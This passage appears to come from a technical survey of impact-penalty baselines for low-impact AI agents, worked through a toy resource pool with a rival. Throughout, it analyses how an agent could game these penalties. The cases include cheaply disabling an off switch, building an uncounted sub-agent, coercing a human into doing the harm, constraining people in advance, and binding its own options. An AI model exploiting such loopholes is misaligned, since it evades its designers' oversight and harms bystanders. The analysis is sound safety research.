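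All of these calculations assume that someone can work out what would have happened without the agent. The proof by Krakovna and colleagues covers only deterministic environments, and the rival in the running example takes exactly one unit per step. Armstrong and Levinstein treat the general case as the fundamental difficulty of the approach, because anything an AI does or refrains from doing slightly rearranges every particle in its future. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast on the day of a very close election. A capricious voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. An exact comparison with the world without the AI would show a different government. Armstrong and Levinstein think the AI's impact should still count as low, because many trivial events could have tipped such an election.

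Lindner and colleagues explain that when an agent in such a world is measured against an exact counterfactual, nearly everything it does, including ordinary movement, leads to a large deviation. At most penalty weights, the agent therefore does nothing. If the designer lowers the weight until the agent starts to act, the penalty is too weak to prevent harm, because the measure doesn't distinguish harm from chaotic drift. Better foresight makes the problem worse, because an agent that can trace the remote consequences of each step finds more deviations to avoid.

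A world full of other agents is sensitive in this way even if the weather is calm. Suppose there are 100 pools of 10 units, each with a rival that takes a unit at each step with a probability of one half, and that the slightest disturbance changes the outcomes of these choices. If the agent does nothing, its deviation is 0. If it makes any move at step 1, each rival's next four choices may differ from the baseline. By step 5, the expected difference is about 1.1 units per pool, or 109 in all. If the agent also takes two units from one of the pools, the expected total rises to about 110. Almost all of the penalty comes from acting at all, and taking the units adds less than 1%.

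Both papers recommend comparing probabilities instead of individual histories. Before anyone has moved, the expected number of free units in each pool after step 5 is 7.5. A slight movement by the agent doesn't change the distribution of free units, so its deviation is 0, while taking two units from one pool lowers that pool's whole distribution by 2. Similarly, the choice of breakfast makes neither candidate more likely to win, as long as the AI can't predict what the voter will do. If it can, and picks the apricots for that reason, the probabilities differ and the choice counts as an impact.

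Armstrong and Levinstein would describe the world by a very large number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their penalties is

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

where $V_w$ is the list of values that these variables have in world $w$. They hope that with millions or billions of variables, an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. This doesn't remove the sensitivity altogether. As Lindner and colleagues note, chaotic effects can show up in broad variables too, and the local weather is one of them. The formula is also insensitive to size. In the original one-pool example, where the rival's behaviour is certain, the baseline gives a probability of 1 to exactly 5 free units at step 5. Taking one unit and taking all five would both reduce that probability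 to 0, so both would score the maximum of 1.

Wainwright and Eckersley used a measure in SafeLife that does depend on size. At the end of an episode, they ran the world for another 1,000 steps and recorded how often each type of cell occupied each position. They did the same for a copy of the level in which the agent had never acted. They then calculated the earth mover's distance between the two results, which depends on how much would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. They intended the measure only for testing, because an agent in training should not have access to a full simulation of its world, and an agent trained on the test measure might learn to satisfy only that measure. Lindner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet turned a comparison of probabilities into a working penalty.

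SafeLife's method relies on the assumption that one long run passes through the same variety of states as many separate runs stopped at the same moment. This is reasonable in SafeLife, where patterns soon settle down or keep changing in much the same way, but it fails when an agent accumulates resources, because accumulation runs in one direction. In the original example, the pool has 5 free units at step 5, but over the next 1,000 steps it has 4, 3, 2, 1 and then none, for an average of 0.01. A distributional baseline for the pool would need many separate simulations, each with a realistic model of the rival and stopped at step 5.

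## Measuring each action against doing nothing for one step

The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares each action with doing nothing for one step, starting from the current state. That state already includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions and other people's responses to them.

In her 2020 post, Vika described this as the baseline that researchers then considered best, because it encourages neither interference nor offsetting, but she argued that it has a fundamental problem with delayed effects. That problem matters for the pool because a rival's accumulation also takes time.

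### Paying once for each change

The actual world and the stepwise baseline differ only in the agent's latest action, so whatever the rival has done by then appears in both. If the agent waits, its deviation is 0 at every step, whether the pool is full or empty. No action can score below 0, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to hold anyone back. (The same zero invites the agent to build a sub-agent and then wait while the sub-agent works, as *Stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* describes.)

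Offsetting disappears because the agent is penalized for a change only in the step when it makes that change. After the agent takes the vase off the conveyor belt, the vase is also off the belt in the next baseline, so putting it back would be a new deviation. In the Vase environment of Krakovna and colleagues, every deviation measure performed well with this baseline, including those that had led to offsetting under initial inaction. Turner and colleagues found the same difference between two planning agents in their own version of the test.

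### Looking further ahead

Restarting the comparison at every step misses delayed effects. In Vika's example, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, and the vase is still intact when the penalty for dropping it is calculated. When the vase hits the ground several steps later, it would have broken whatever the agent did in the latest step. The baseline therefore includes the broken vase, so the agent isn't penalized for it.

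A fence at the pool also has a delayed effect. The rival has already taken its first unit when the agent makes its first move, so 9 units are free whether the agent builds the fence or waits, and the deviation is 0. The fence first makes a difference at step 2, but by then the baseline includes it too. Without some way of looking ahead, the agent could permanently shut out the rival without ever incurring a penalty.

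Inaction rollouts are the usual remedy. The designer runs two forecasts, one from the state after the agent's action and one from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in both. The penalty depends on how much the forecasts differ. In the high-rise example, the vase breaks in the first forecast and survives in the second, so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

The table shows this comparison for the agent's first move at the pool. It uses the all-change version of the simple measure, the difference in free units.

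| First move | No rollout | Rollout to step 5 | Rollout to step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes one unit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Builds the fence | 0 | 4 | 9 |

With a rollout to step 10, the fence incurs a penalty of 9, because nine units are still free in one forecast and none in the other. The agent incurs this penalty only once, because at step 2 the fence is part of the baseline and waiting has no penalty again. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the designer now has to offer a reward of a little over 0.9 for the fence, compared with more than 4.5 under initial inaction.

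The agent also no longer has a reason to take the fence down afterwards, so it leaves the fence up, as the designers intended. Suppose the designers again give a reward of 5 for a removable fence. The penalty for building it is 0.9, which leaves the agent with 4.1. If the agent removed the fence at its second move, the rival would take eight more units by step 10, and the agent would lose another 0.8.

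The length of the forecast affects the result. Taking one unit scores 1 with a rollout to step 5 and 0 with a rollout to step 10, by which time the pool is empty in both forecasts. Turner and colleagues compared forecasts at a single later moment, time step 9 in their experiments, and reported that their results did not depend on the length so long as it covered the relevant events. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a single comparison misses effects that appear after the chosen moment. They use an average over all later steps, with less weight on the more distant ones:

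$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $V$ is the quantity the designer measures, $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ further steps of inaction, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The deviation is the difference in this average between the actual and baseline states. If $V$ is the number of free units and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the fence scores about 5.5 and taking one unit scores about 0.6. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the scores are about 8.6 and 0.09, because most of the forecast's weight then falls on the long period after the rival would have emptied the pool.

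An inaction rollout also assumes that the agent never acts again. At the pool, an agent that puts up a fence for one step during a repair therefore gets the same penalty of 9 as an agent that means to leave it there permanently. Lindner and colleagues object that when an agent jumps, the forecast leaves out its landing, because it assumes the agent does nothing in mid-air. They suggest forecasting with the agent's actual policy instead.

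### What the rival has already taken

Suppose the agent waits for five steps. After the rival's move at step 6, the rival holds six units and four are free. If the agent could now return all six to the pool, 10 units would be free against a baseline of 4, a deviation of 6. A rollout to step 10 gives the same figure, since the rival would take four more units either way, leaving six free if the agent returns the units and none if it does nothing. Returning the units would have removed the agent's penalty under the starting-state baseline, but here it counts as a large new impact.

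The agent is penalized 1 for saving a unit before the rival takes it and 1 for returning the unit afterwards, but it isn't penalized when the rival takes it. Each time the agent waits, the rival's holdings therefore become a little more secure against a low-impact agent, because whatever the rival gained in the last step is part of the default in the next. This happens whether or not the rival was entitled to the units.

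The loss-only version penalizes neither saving nor returning, because each leaves more units in the pool than the baseline does. A slight task reward would then be enough to make the agent act against the rival. Without one, the agent has no reason to act, since waiting also incurs no penalty.

### Doors, red lights and a faster rival

So far the rival's behaviour has not been the agent's doing. The stepwise baseline has more trouble when it partly is.

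In the first of Vika's two examples, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. Once the door is open, an open door is the default, so the agent has no reason to close it as it leaves. A rollout doesn't help. In the version where wind through the open door would break a vase, Lindner and colleagues note that the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door and saves the vase.

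In the second example, an agent drives along a straight road to a destination where it will collect a reward. After the agent accelerates, the car keeps moving at constant speed unless the agent acts again. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts that the car will hit the pedestrian, and the agent incurs the penalty for the collision then. The collision is now the default, so driving through the light adds no further penalty, while braking would probably incur one for departing from that default. Under initial inaction, the car never left and the pedestrian is alive in the baseline, so the agent has a reason to stop.

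In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested that the example showed a need to tell the agent more about what things mean, since a dead pedestrian matters and a pigeon startled off the road doesn't. Vika disagreed. She thought the baseline should give the agent an incentive to undo any delayed effect it has set off, and the deviation measure should give the pedestrian more weight than the pigeon. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no incentive to undo either effect.

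The same thing can happen at the pool. Suppose the agent has to open a second gate on its first move to bring in equipment. With two gates open, the rival takes two units per step from step 2 onwards. The agent can shut the second gate on its second move, once the equipment is in, and the rival then goes back to one unit per step. The table uses rollouts to step 5 for the stepwise baseline and adds up the deviations over the first five steps for initial inaction.

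| After opening the gate, the agent | Free units after step 5 | Stepwise deviation, total | Initial inaction deviation, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it open | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Shuts it at its second move | 4 | 7 | 4 |

If the agent had never opened the gate, five units would be free after step 5. Opening it therefore incurs an immediate penalty of 4 under the stepwise baseline. Shutting it again keeps three units from the rival, but the stepwise baseline adds a further penalty of 3 for this. Under initial inaction, shutting the gate lowers the total penalty from 10 to 4.

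The loss-only version doesn't penalize shutting the gate, but it gives the agent no reason to shut it either, so the agent might leave it open to save a move. This version can also penalize undoing an action rather than the action itself. With a removable fence and a rollout to step 10, putting the fence up incurs no penalty because it only increases the number of free units. Taking it down at the next move incurs a penalty of 8 because it exposes eight units to the rival. An agent that needed the fence for one step of repairs would therefore have a good reason to leave it standing.

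The penalty is still useful in these cases. The agent incurs the full penalty when it opens the gate, before the effects occur, so it would bring its equipment in another way if doing so reduced its reward by less than the penalty. The baseline fails when the task requires the agent to start something and then stop it. Vika attributes this failure to the same feature that prevents offsetting. Because the agent always takes the results of its past actions as given, it won't undo its accidents, just as it won't undo its task.

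Rollouts can also penalize the agent for ordinary care. A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* describes a car on a winding road, where the agent has to keep turning the wheel to avoid a crash. At each bend, doing nothing would send the car off the road, so each turn of the wheel may incur a penalty. Under initial inaction, the baseline is a world where the agent never set off and there is no crash to avoid, so staying on the road doesn't count as a deviation.

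### Attainable utility when someone else is taking

The simple measure counts free units and ignores who holds the rest. Turner and colleagues' own method, Attainable Utility Preservation, combines the stepwise baseline with the attainable utility measure. For an action $a$ in state $s$, the penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

where $\varnothing$ is the noop. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and pursued that goal from then on. The agent's reward for an action is its task reward minus $\lambda \cdot \text{Penalty}/\text{Scale}$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight and Scale is the sum of the $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$. The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units in which the designer happened to write the auxiliary goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in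 *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, carry this form of penalty over to language-model agents, with a cautious action such as deferring as the default.

Consider a single auxiliary goal, to hold as many units as possible in the end, with no discount for units that come later. If there is no rival, an agent facing a full pool can eventually hold all 10 units whether it takes one now or waits. The penalty for taking is 0, and it stays 0 until the pool is empty. (Turner and colleagues do discount later rewards, with a factor of 0.996. If the goal paid 1 for each unit at the moment the agent took it, the first taking would cost about 0.04.)

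With the rival added and the fence left out for now, 9 units are free after the rival's first move. The agent ends up with 5 if it takes one at every step, but it can get only 4 if it waits once first, so the penalty for taking is 1. At each of its next four moves, it can still reach 5 if it takes and 4 if it waits, so the penalty is again 1. Keeping an equal share of the pool therefore brings a total penalty of 5 before scaling. With Turner and colleagues' scaling and their default weight of 0.67, the penalty is about 0.17 of task reward per unit.

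If the agent waits at its first move, it finds 8 unclaimed units at its second. It can then reach 4 units whether it takes one now or waits once more, so taking one carries no penalty. The same is true with 6, 4 and 2 units left, because an even number always gives the agent one move to spare. By giving up one unit at the start, the agent can therefore collect four without any penalty. A rollout to step 10 removes this loophole. The rival would take everything the agent leaves, so an agent that takes one more unit and then stops always ends up with exactly one more than if it had stopped immediately, and every unit carries a penalty of 1.

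An agent that waits throughout receives no penalty, with or without rollouts. At the start it could have reached 5 units, and by the end it can reach none. This decline never counts against an action, because at each step it is what happens when the agent does nothing. If the agent had some units of its own and the rival stole three of them, the agent would receive no penalty for the theft but a penalty of 3 for recovering them. A low-impact agent of this kind therefore lets the rival take its units unless its task reward for holding them exceeds the penalty.

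With a loss-only penalty, the agent no longer risks losing everything, but it may accumulate units as fast as its rival. Taking a unit never reduces what the agent could hold, so the penalty is 0 and the agent can keep its half of the pool. It also has no reason to stop at half. If the rival breaks down for a while, the agent can take the units the rival would have taken.

In the earlier post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner wrote that the approach seemed to make major progress against an AI's drive to acquire resources. The pool example supports this for an agent penalized for gains, as long as another agent wants the same units. Without competition, the agent could take the same units later, so taking them now adds nothing to the undiscounted penalty.

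### One move short of a fence

With the fence available again, the agent can secure many units much more quickly. After the rival's first move, the agent can fence off the remaining 9 units and take them whenever it likes. If it waits one step, the rival takes another unit and the agent can fence off 8. The penalty for building the fence now is therefore only 1, no higher than the penalty for taking a single unit in the pool without a fence, even though the fence permanently excludes the rival.

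The reason is that $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ assumes the agent does nothing for one step and then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can, which means building the fence at the next opportunity. The penalty therefore mostly compares building the fence now with building it one step later, rather than with never building it. Once the fence is up, the rival is gone, and taking units once again incurs no penalty. The agent can end up with nine of the ten units for a total penalty of 1.

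Turner and colleagues illustrate the same fault using an off switch. Their agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch at step 1, the penalty is 1. Comparing disabling the switch with actually being shut down would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. In their experiments, the version without rollouts disabled the switch at the same penalty weights as the starting-state version.

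With a rollout to step 10, the penalty for the fence is 9, because the forecast with the fence ends with nine unclaimed units that the agent could take, while the forecast without it ends with an empty pool. The agent is still penalized only for becoming able to take the units. Taking them afterward adds no penalty, because the fence has already secured all nine for it. Under the loss-only version, the fence incurs no penalty with or without a rollout.

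The full method, with the stepwise baseline, rollouts and a penalty on both gains and losses, was the only one of the seven agents in Turner and colleagues' comparison to pass all five tests. The version without rollouts and the loss-only version each failed only the off-switch test. None of the five environments contained a competitor, though. The other moving things were a pacing human, a vase on a belt and a pallet.

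In the comments on Vika's post, Koen Holtman argued that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more agents with different goals seek power in the same environment, so researchers need models with at least two players. Turner thought that a minimal design shouldn't have to account for other agents' power, and that it would be enough if the AI gained little power for itself, though he added that he was by then thinking more about the case with several players. An agent that waits beside the pool fully satisfies Turner's condition, but the rival still ends with ten units, and Holtman's concern is about worlds that contain such a rival.

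### Paying to give up an option

Vika's problem arises when the agent considers what it has already started, but another arises when it anticipates future penalties. Armstrong (2020), in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, argues that an agent with the stepwise baseline is time-inconsistent, meaning that it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. Such an agent is open to a money pump, in which something in its environment repeatedly extracts reward from it and gives nothing in return.

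Armstrong imagines a robot that earns a reward the first time it stands on a blue button. Its auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button, and later rewards count for less. Each step towards or away from the red button changes how soon the robot could press it, and so incurs a penalty. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three squares of the red one, while a detour of 46 steps stays at least seven squares away. If the robot can prevent itself from moving south for long enough, it does better than on either route. It incurs one penalty for losing easy access to the red button, and can then walk straight to the blue one without incurring any more. This restriction helps because the penalty depends on what the robot could do, even though it was never going to press the red button.

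A fence-building agent could use this if it can disable its own intake so that it can never take a unit again. The auxiliary goal is still to hold units, and the forecasts are still compared only at step 10. If the agent disables its intake at its first move, the penalty is 0, because in both forecasts the pool is empty by step 10 and the agent holds nothing. It then builds the fence at its second move. Eight units stay in the pool, but the agent cannot take them, so the penalty is again 0. Building the fence at the first move would have incurred a penalty of 9. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent would give up almost 0.9 of reward to be able to disable its intake first, and the rival loses access to the pool either way.

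Averaging over all later steps reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it. With a discount factor of 0.9, disabling the intake incurs a penalty of about 2.9 and the fence then adds nothing, while the fence alone incurs about 6.1. A larger set of auxiliary goals would probably help more, since an agent that permanently disables part of itself becomes worse at many things. Nobody has tested either change with a rival present.

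A commenter on Armstrong's post thought such behaviour might sometimes be welcome, because an agent that gains only the narrow ability its task requires is safer than one that gains power in general. This is a fair point about the fence, since designers who want a fence may well prefer a builder that can't take the units for itself. But the penalty measured the fence only through the agent's own prospects of holding units, so with such a builder it no longer measures what happens to the rival.

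Changing the baseline would not fix this, since Armstrong shows that the robot has a similar incentive under the starting-state and initial inaction baselines. In both, the reference robot stays seven squares from the red button, so the real robot gains by making sure it can never get there in fewer than seven turns. The simple count of free units avoids the problem because it does not depend on the agent's options. With that measure and a rollout to step 10, the penalty for a fence at the second move is 8 whether or not the agent has disabled its intake.

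## Baselines that take other agents' reactions into account

The three standard baselines treat a rival much like any mechanical process in the environment. A forecast may include the rival's behaviour, but the penalty doesn't distinguish between what the agent does and what others choose to do in response. In 2018, shortly before he proposed attainable utility, Turner tried to draw that distinction. He wanted to model other people as agents who make choices, so that a machine under the penalty would neither restrain them nor be penalized for everything they did.

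### Three ways to assign effects

Turner's model has a machine, M, and a human, H, who can also stand for everyone else in the environment. Each follows a policy, $\pi_M$ or $\pi_H$, that determines how it chooses actions. Let $E(\pi_H, \pi_M)$ be the set of all immediate and delayed effects that result when both follow their policies. The task is to identify which of these effects M is responsible for.

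If each party acts only once, M can compare its plan with doing nothing:

$$E(\pi_H, \pi_M) - E(\pi_H, \varnothing)$$

The minus sign removes every effect that would also have occurred if M had taken the noop, $\varnothing$. In Turner's example, M faces two buttons, one of which razes a city in return for 0.001 units of utility. The ruined city appears only in the first set, so it counts as M's effect. H has no chance to react, so M must have caused every effect that remains after the subtraction.

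When both parties act repeatedly, H can see what M does and change its mind. Turner first assumed a stationary environment, in which earlier actions never alter which actions are available later or what they do. Suppose M presses a harmful button and H, having seen this, presses a worse one that it would otherwise have left alone. The first formula makes M answer for both. Turner therefore changed the comparison, so that H acts as if it had seen M carry out its plan while M actually does nothing:

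$$E(\pi_H, \pi_M) - E(\pi_H \mid \pi_M, \varnothing)$$

Here $\pi_H \mid \pi_M$ means the actions H would choose after observing M's plan. H now presses the worse button in both worlds, so M is held responsible only for its own action.

This baseline fails when M's actions change what H is able to do. Suppose M pushes a vase to the left, which puts it within H's reach, and H decides to break it. In the comparison world, H repeats the same motions, but the vase survives because M never moved it. The baseline therefore attributes the broken vase to M, even though H decided to break it.

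For the general case, Turner went through M's plan one step at a time. At each step $t$, M compares two forecasts. In one it follows its plan up to and including step $t$ and then stops, and in the other it stops one step sooner. One way to write the rule is

$$E(\pi_H, \pi_M) \cap \bigcup_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ E(\pi_H^{:t}, \pi_M^{:t}) - E(\pi_H^{:t}, \pi_M^{:t-1}) \Big]$$

where $T$ is the length of the plan and $\pi^{:t}$ means following a policy for $t$ steps and taking noops afterwards. H behaves identically in the two forecasts, because it hasn't yet had time to respond to M's action at step $t$. If M pushes the vase at step 1 and H breaks it at step 2, the comparison for step 1 ends before H can break anything. By the comparison for step 2, M has pushed the vase in both forecasts and H breaks it in both. The breakage never appears in a difference, so M doesn't answer for it.

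The first term limits the penalty to effects that really happen. Without it, M would incur a penalty for knocking a vase off a table and catching it, because the vase shatters in the forecast where M stops after the first action.

The number of forecasts grows with the number of steps but not with the number of agents, which would help in a crowded environment. However, the method assumes that M recognizes every agent around it, predicts them all perfectly and knows how they would act in situations that never arise.

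Krakovna replied in the comments that the model should cover any process that reacts to M, not only humans. She also worried that the scheme would miss delayed effects, as when M puts a vase on a conveyor belt and it breaks several steps later. Turner clarified that both forecasts keep running after M stops, so M is penalized for the vase once, when it places the vase on the belt. Krakovna's two points are hard to satisfy together, because if the belt counts as a reacting process, the formula above halts it along with H and the forecasts omit the breakage. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of the world count as agents and which count as machinery.

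### Clinginess or scapegoating

The general scheme removes clinginess, since M gains nothing by restraining people whose effects never count against it. But it also lets M avoid the penalty by getting H to do the damage, which is called scapegoating. If M threatens H at step 1 and H breaks the vase at step 2, the formula still attributes the breakage to H's decision, as it did when H acted freely. In Turner's description, M can threaten H with something terrible or, if it can physically affect H, use more direct coercion.

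He concluded that impact measures lie on a continuum. At one end, the measure counts all the effects of M's actions, including other people's responses, which gives M a reason to take away their freedom to respond. At the other end, the measure doesn't count their responses, and the designer assumes that M cannot corrupt these people.

An intermediate rule would have to distinguish a vase that H breaks at gunpoint from one that H breaks for its own reasons after M acts. Turner illustrated the difficulty with a small forest fire. M might light it, persuade someone to light it, unintentionally provoke someone into lighting it, set off a complicated chain of events that convinces someone to light it, or cause a tiny disturbance that eventually leads to a fire. Strictly speaking, all five cases have the same structure, because the fire happens if M acts and not otherwise. Turner became more pessimistic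 about finding a concise rule that avoids value judgments about acceptable influence, though he thought something like the Shapley value, a formula for dividing credit among contributors, might help.

Krakovna agreed that the incentive to manipulate people could be very bad. She was less sure that an agent held accountable for human reactions would put people in stasis, because that is itself a large effect. Such an agent might instead avoid undue influence on people, which would be good. She suggested that the real trade-off might be between offsetting and manipulation. The stepwise comparison prevents offsetting but permits manipulation, while comparison with a world where the agent never acted does the reverse, and she wondered whether some combination could avoid both.

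Such an agent would also avoid influence that isn't undue, however. In another discussion, a commenter imagined an AI that develops a cure for cancer and keeps it secret, because people who learned of the cure would use it. Turner agreed that this could happen.

Krakovna and Turner returned to the question when discussing the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts. An agent using this baseline has no reason to suppress people's reactions once it has acted, but Krakovna pointed out that it does take them into account beforehand, and so prefers actions that lead people to change the environment less. She called this "ex ante clinginess" and considered it desirable, since it also discourages the agent from causing harm indirectly. Turner agreed that it was a good property in the hands of a reasonable person, but he worried about an agent that constrains people as much as it can in advance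 so that they have no reaction to count.

### Supplying the rival, or restraining it first

Both dangers arise in the pool example. Suppose the agent owns a pump that would let the rival take two units per step instead of one. If the agent sells the pump at its first move, the rival uses it from step 2 onwards, and the pool has one free unit after step 5 instead of five free units. The table gives the unweighted penalty for three possible first moves. Both penalty columns use the all-change difference in free units, and the middle column uses a rollout to step 5 that includes the rival's behaviour.

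| First move | Stepwise baseline with rollout | Turner's general scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one unit | 1 | 1 |
| Sells the pump to the rival | 4 | 0 |
| Builds the fence | 4 | 0 |

In Turner's scheme, the sale has no penalty because the rival stops acting in both forecasts before it can use the pump, so the agent will sell at any price above zero. With the rollout and a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent will sell only for more than 0.4. An agent that cannot take units itself without a large penalty could therefore make money by helping a less cautious system take them.

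Lending the pump works similarly. The agent incurs the rollout penalty of 4 when it hands the pump over, and another 3 if it takes it back at its second move, as when it shut the second gate. Turner's scheme doesn't penalize taking the pump back, but gives the agent no reason to do it.

Neither penalty applies to a leak that the agent allows by doing nothing. Suppose the pump is unlocked and the rival will find it at step 2 unless the agent locks it away. Leaving it there is the same as doing nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty, even with a rollout. Locking it away would count as a deviation of 4, because by default the rival gets the pump.

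Turner's scheme assigns zero to the fence for the same reason it assigns zero to the sale. The rival stops acting in the scheme's forecasts, so the fence has nothing left to prevent. Turner recognized this gap and told Krakovna that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset.

The opposite danger can arise when there is no pump and the rival reacts to competition. If the agent takes a unit at its first move, the rival starts taking two per step, and the pool is empty after step 5. The pool would still have held five units then if the agent had waited, so the stepwise baseline gives a penalty of 5, of which only 1 is for the agent's own unit.

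Suppose the agent can first fit a limiter that holds the rival to one unit per step. The limiter has no penalty, because the rival would have taken one per step anyway. If the agent then takes a unit at its second move, the penalty is 1. At a weight of 0.1, the agent would give up almost 0.4 of task reward to restrain the rival before taking the unit. Under the loss-only version, it could equally well use the fence, which has no penalty and prevents any reaction.

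This supports Turner's worry, but the result is partly due to a crude measure that ignores the limiter itself. A measure such as relative reachability could count the states that the limiter puts out of reach, which is close to Krakovna's point about stasis. The incentive to fit the limiter would then depend on whether that loss was smaller than the reaction the limiter prevented.

### Building a second agent

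Turner took the trade-off as evidence that any penalty based on the state of the world requires a value judgment about responsibility. Attainable utility avoids that judgment by measuring what the agent itself could achieve. This creates a different loophole, because the agent can give abilities to a machine that the measure doesn't count as the agent.

Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, works through the loophole with the robot from his argument about time inconsistency. The blue button again earns the reward and the red button is the auxiliary goal, but now any robot reaching them counts. The robot can assemble three nearby pieces of machinery into a sub-agent as capable as itself.

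With the stepwise baseline, the robot can stand still indefinitely once the sub-agent exists, so only the construction could incur a penalty. The robot builds the sub-agent without legs and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then act freely. At every stage, the robot's best way to get the red button pressed is still to walk to it, and the two idle turns ensure that the sub-agent can't interfere. The robot's prospects on the auxiliary goal never change, so neither building nor activating the sub-agent incurs a penalty.

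Inaction rollouts make this harder. If the forecast assumes inaction and the robot really is inactive, the sub-agent can't tell the forecast from the real world, so it has to behave acceptably in both. The problem is then much the same as under the initial inaction baseline.

Under that baseline, a penalty on gains keeps the robot away from the red button, because getting closer would make it too easy to press. The sub-agent can walk past the button without incurring the penalty, because the penalty depends on what would happen if the *robot* switched to pursuing the auxiliary goal, and the robot is still far away. This works only if the robot can't control the sub-agent. If it could shout "go south!" and the sub-agent would obey, the robot would be one order away from pressing the button and would incur the penalty. Pressing the button would also incur the penalty, since it would raise the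 expected reward on the auxiliary goal, so the sub-agent is free to gain the power to press the button but not to use it.

The penalty on losses works better. If the sub-agent has no legs and the robot gives away its own, the robot can no longer reach the red button and incurs a penalty for the loss. Armstrong concludes that sub-agents largely defeat attainable utility's purpose of limiting an agent's power, but not relative reachability's purpose of preserving access to other states. If the measure penalizes both gains and losses, the agent has to satisfy more constraints at once. He thinks a capable agent could still do so, but his demonstrations are toy cases.

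At the pool, the agent could build a collector at its first move. From step 2, the collector takes one unit per step after the rival's turn and uses its units for the agent's task, but never gives the agent any. The pool is empty at step 6, when the collector has taken four units and the rival six. The agent's auxiliary goal is again to hold as many units as possible, with a rollout to step 10. If the agent took four units itself, the penalty would be 4. Building the collector has a penalty of 0, because the agent holds nothing at step 10 whether or not it builds the collector. If the agent could order the collector to hand over its units, the penalty would again be 4.

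The simple count of free units detects the effect of building the collector if the rollout ends soon enough. With a rollout to step 5, building it gives a deviation of 4, since the count doesn't depend on who takes the units. But this measure also holds the agent responsible for what other parties take because of its actions, which brings back the problem of clinginess.

The penalty could be extended to whatever the sub-agent can do, but Armstrong objects that the designer would then have to define a sub-agent in advance. A sub-agent might have no recognizable policy. It could even be a boulder that the robot sets rolling towards the blue button, and it makes little sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it decided to go south.

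A commenter on Armstrong's post considered deleting the do-nothing term, $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, which the loophole exploits. The penalty would then depend on the level of the agent's prospects instead of on a difference, and other people can raise that level too. For example, if a human is about to press the red button, the robot only has to wait for the auxiliary goal to be achieved. The human's contribution normally cancels because it appears in both terms of the difference, but without the do-nothing term, the robot can reduce its penalty by keeping the human from becoming too good at the goal. The commenter attributed this problem to the fact that the penalty does not distinguish humans from sub-agents. Another participant replied that, in a fully observable world, the change would stop only people who were actually pursuing the goal.

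The same commenter compared the problem to parents whose son breaks a vase. Responsibility depends on the boy's age and much else, and the commenter expected a robust measure to need similar detail about its environment. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a red herring and arguing that simple measures already work in complex environments. He later proposed using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal, so that the agent would be penalized for becoming better at its task. He expected this to rule out Armstrong's trick. The proposal might work on the collector, which is useful to the agent only because it advances the agent's task.

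### Counting what other agents can do

A designer can also count effects on other agents directly. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes an agent that attributes to others some of the kinds of reward it receives, without knowing their goals or how they learn. The paper presents this as likely to complement a general impact penalty. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) also connects consideration for others with avoiding side effects. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) relates it to the problem of aligning AI with people whose values differ.

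Projection is unreliable when parties want different things from the same resource. An agent that values water for its own work may assume that a rival values it equally, and so leave it to a hoarder as readily as to a family that needs it.

A different approach is to protect people's ability to act, whatever they want to do with it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use a quantity called empowerment to study this. Their version is

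$$E_i^H(s) = I(A^i_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

where $A^i_{0:H-1}$ is the sequence of actions that person $i$ takes over $H$ steps, $S_H$ is the state at the end, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing the actions reveals about the resulting state. Of two people locked in separate rooms, the one with a key has more empowerment, even if that person never uses it.

Suppose that, at each of three steps, the rival at the pool chooses at random whether to take a unit, and the state is the number of free units. With at least three units free and nobody else taking any, the rival's empowerment is about 1.8 bits. With one unit left it is about 0.5 bits, and if a fence blocks the rival, it is 0. A penalty for reducing the rival's empowerment would therefore discourage the agent from building the fence or taking the last units, whether the rival was dangerous or harmless. Empowerment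 also falls to 0 when the rival has emptied the pool, so a designer who wanted to measure the rival's power would have to include what the rival can do with the units it holds.

Yang and colleagues argue that relative reachability and attainable utility can miss the other person's loss of influence over outcomes. The assistant's actions may keep a state accessible even though the other person's actions no longer affect whether it comes about. Empowerment captures this loss because it depends on the connection between the person's actions and the outcome.

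### Helping one person at another's expense

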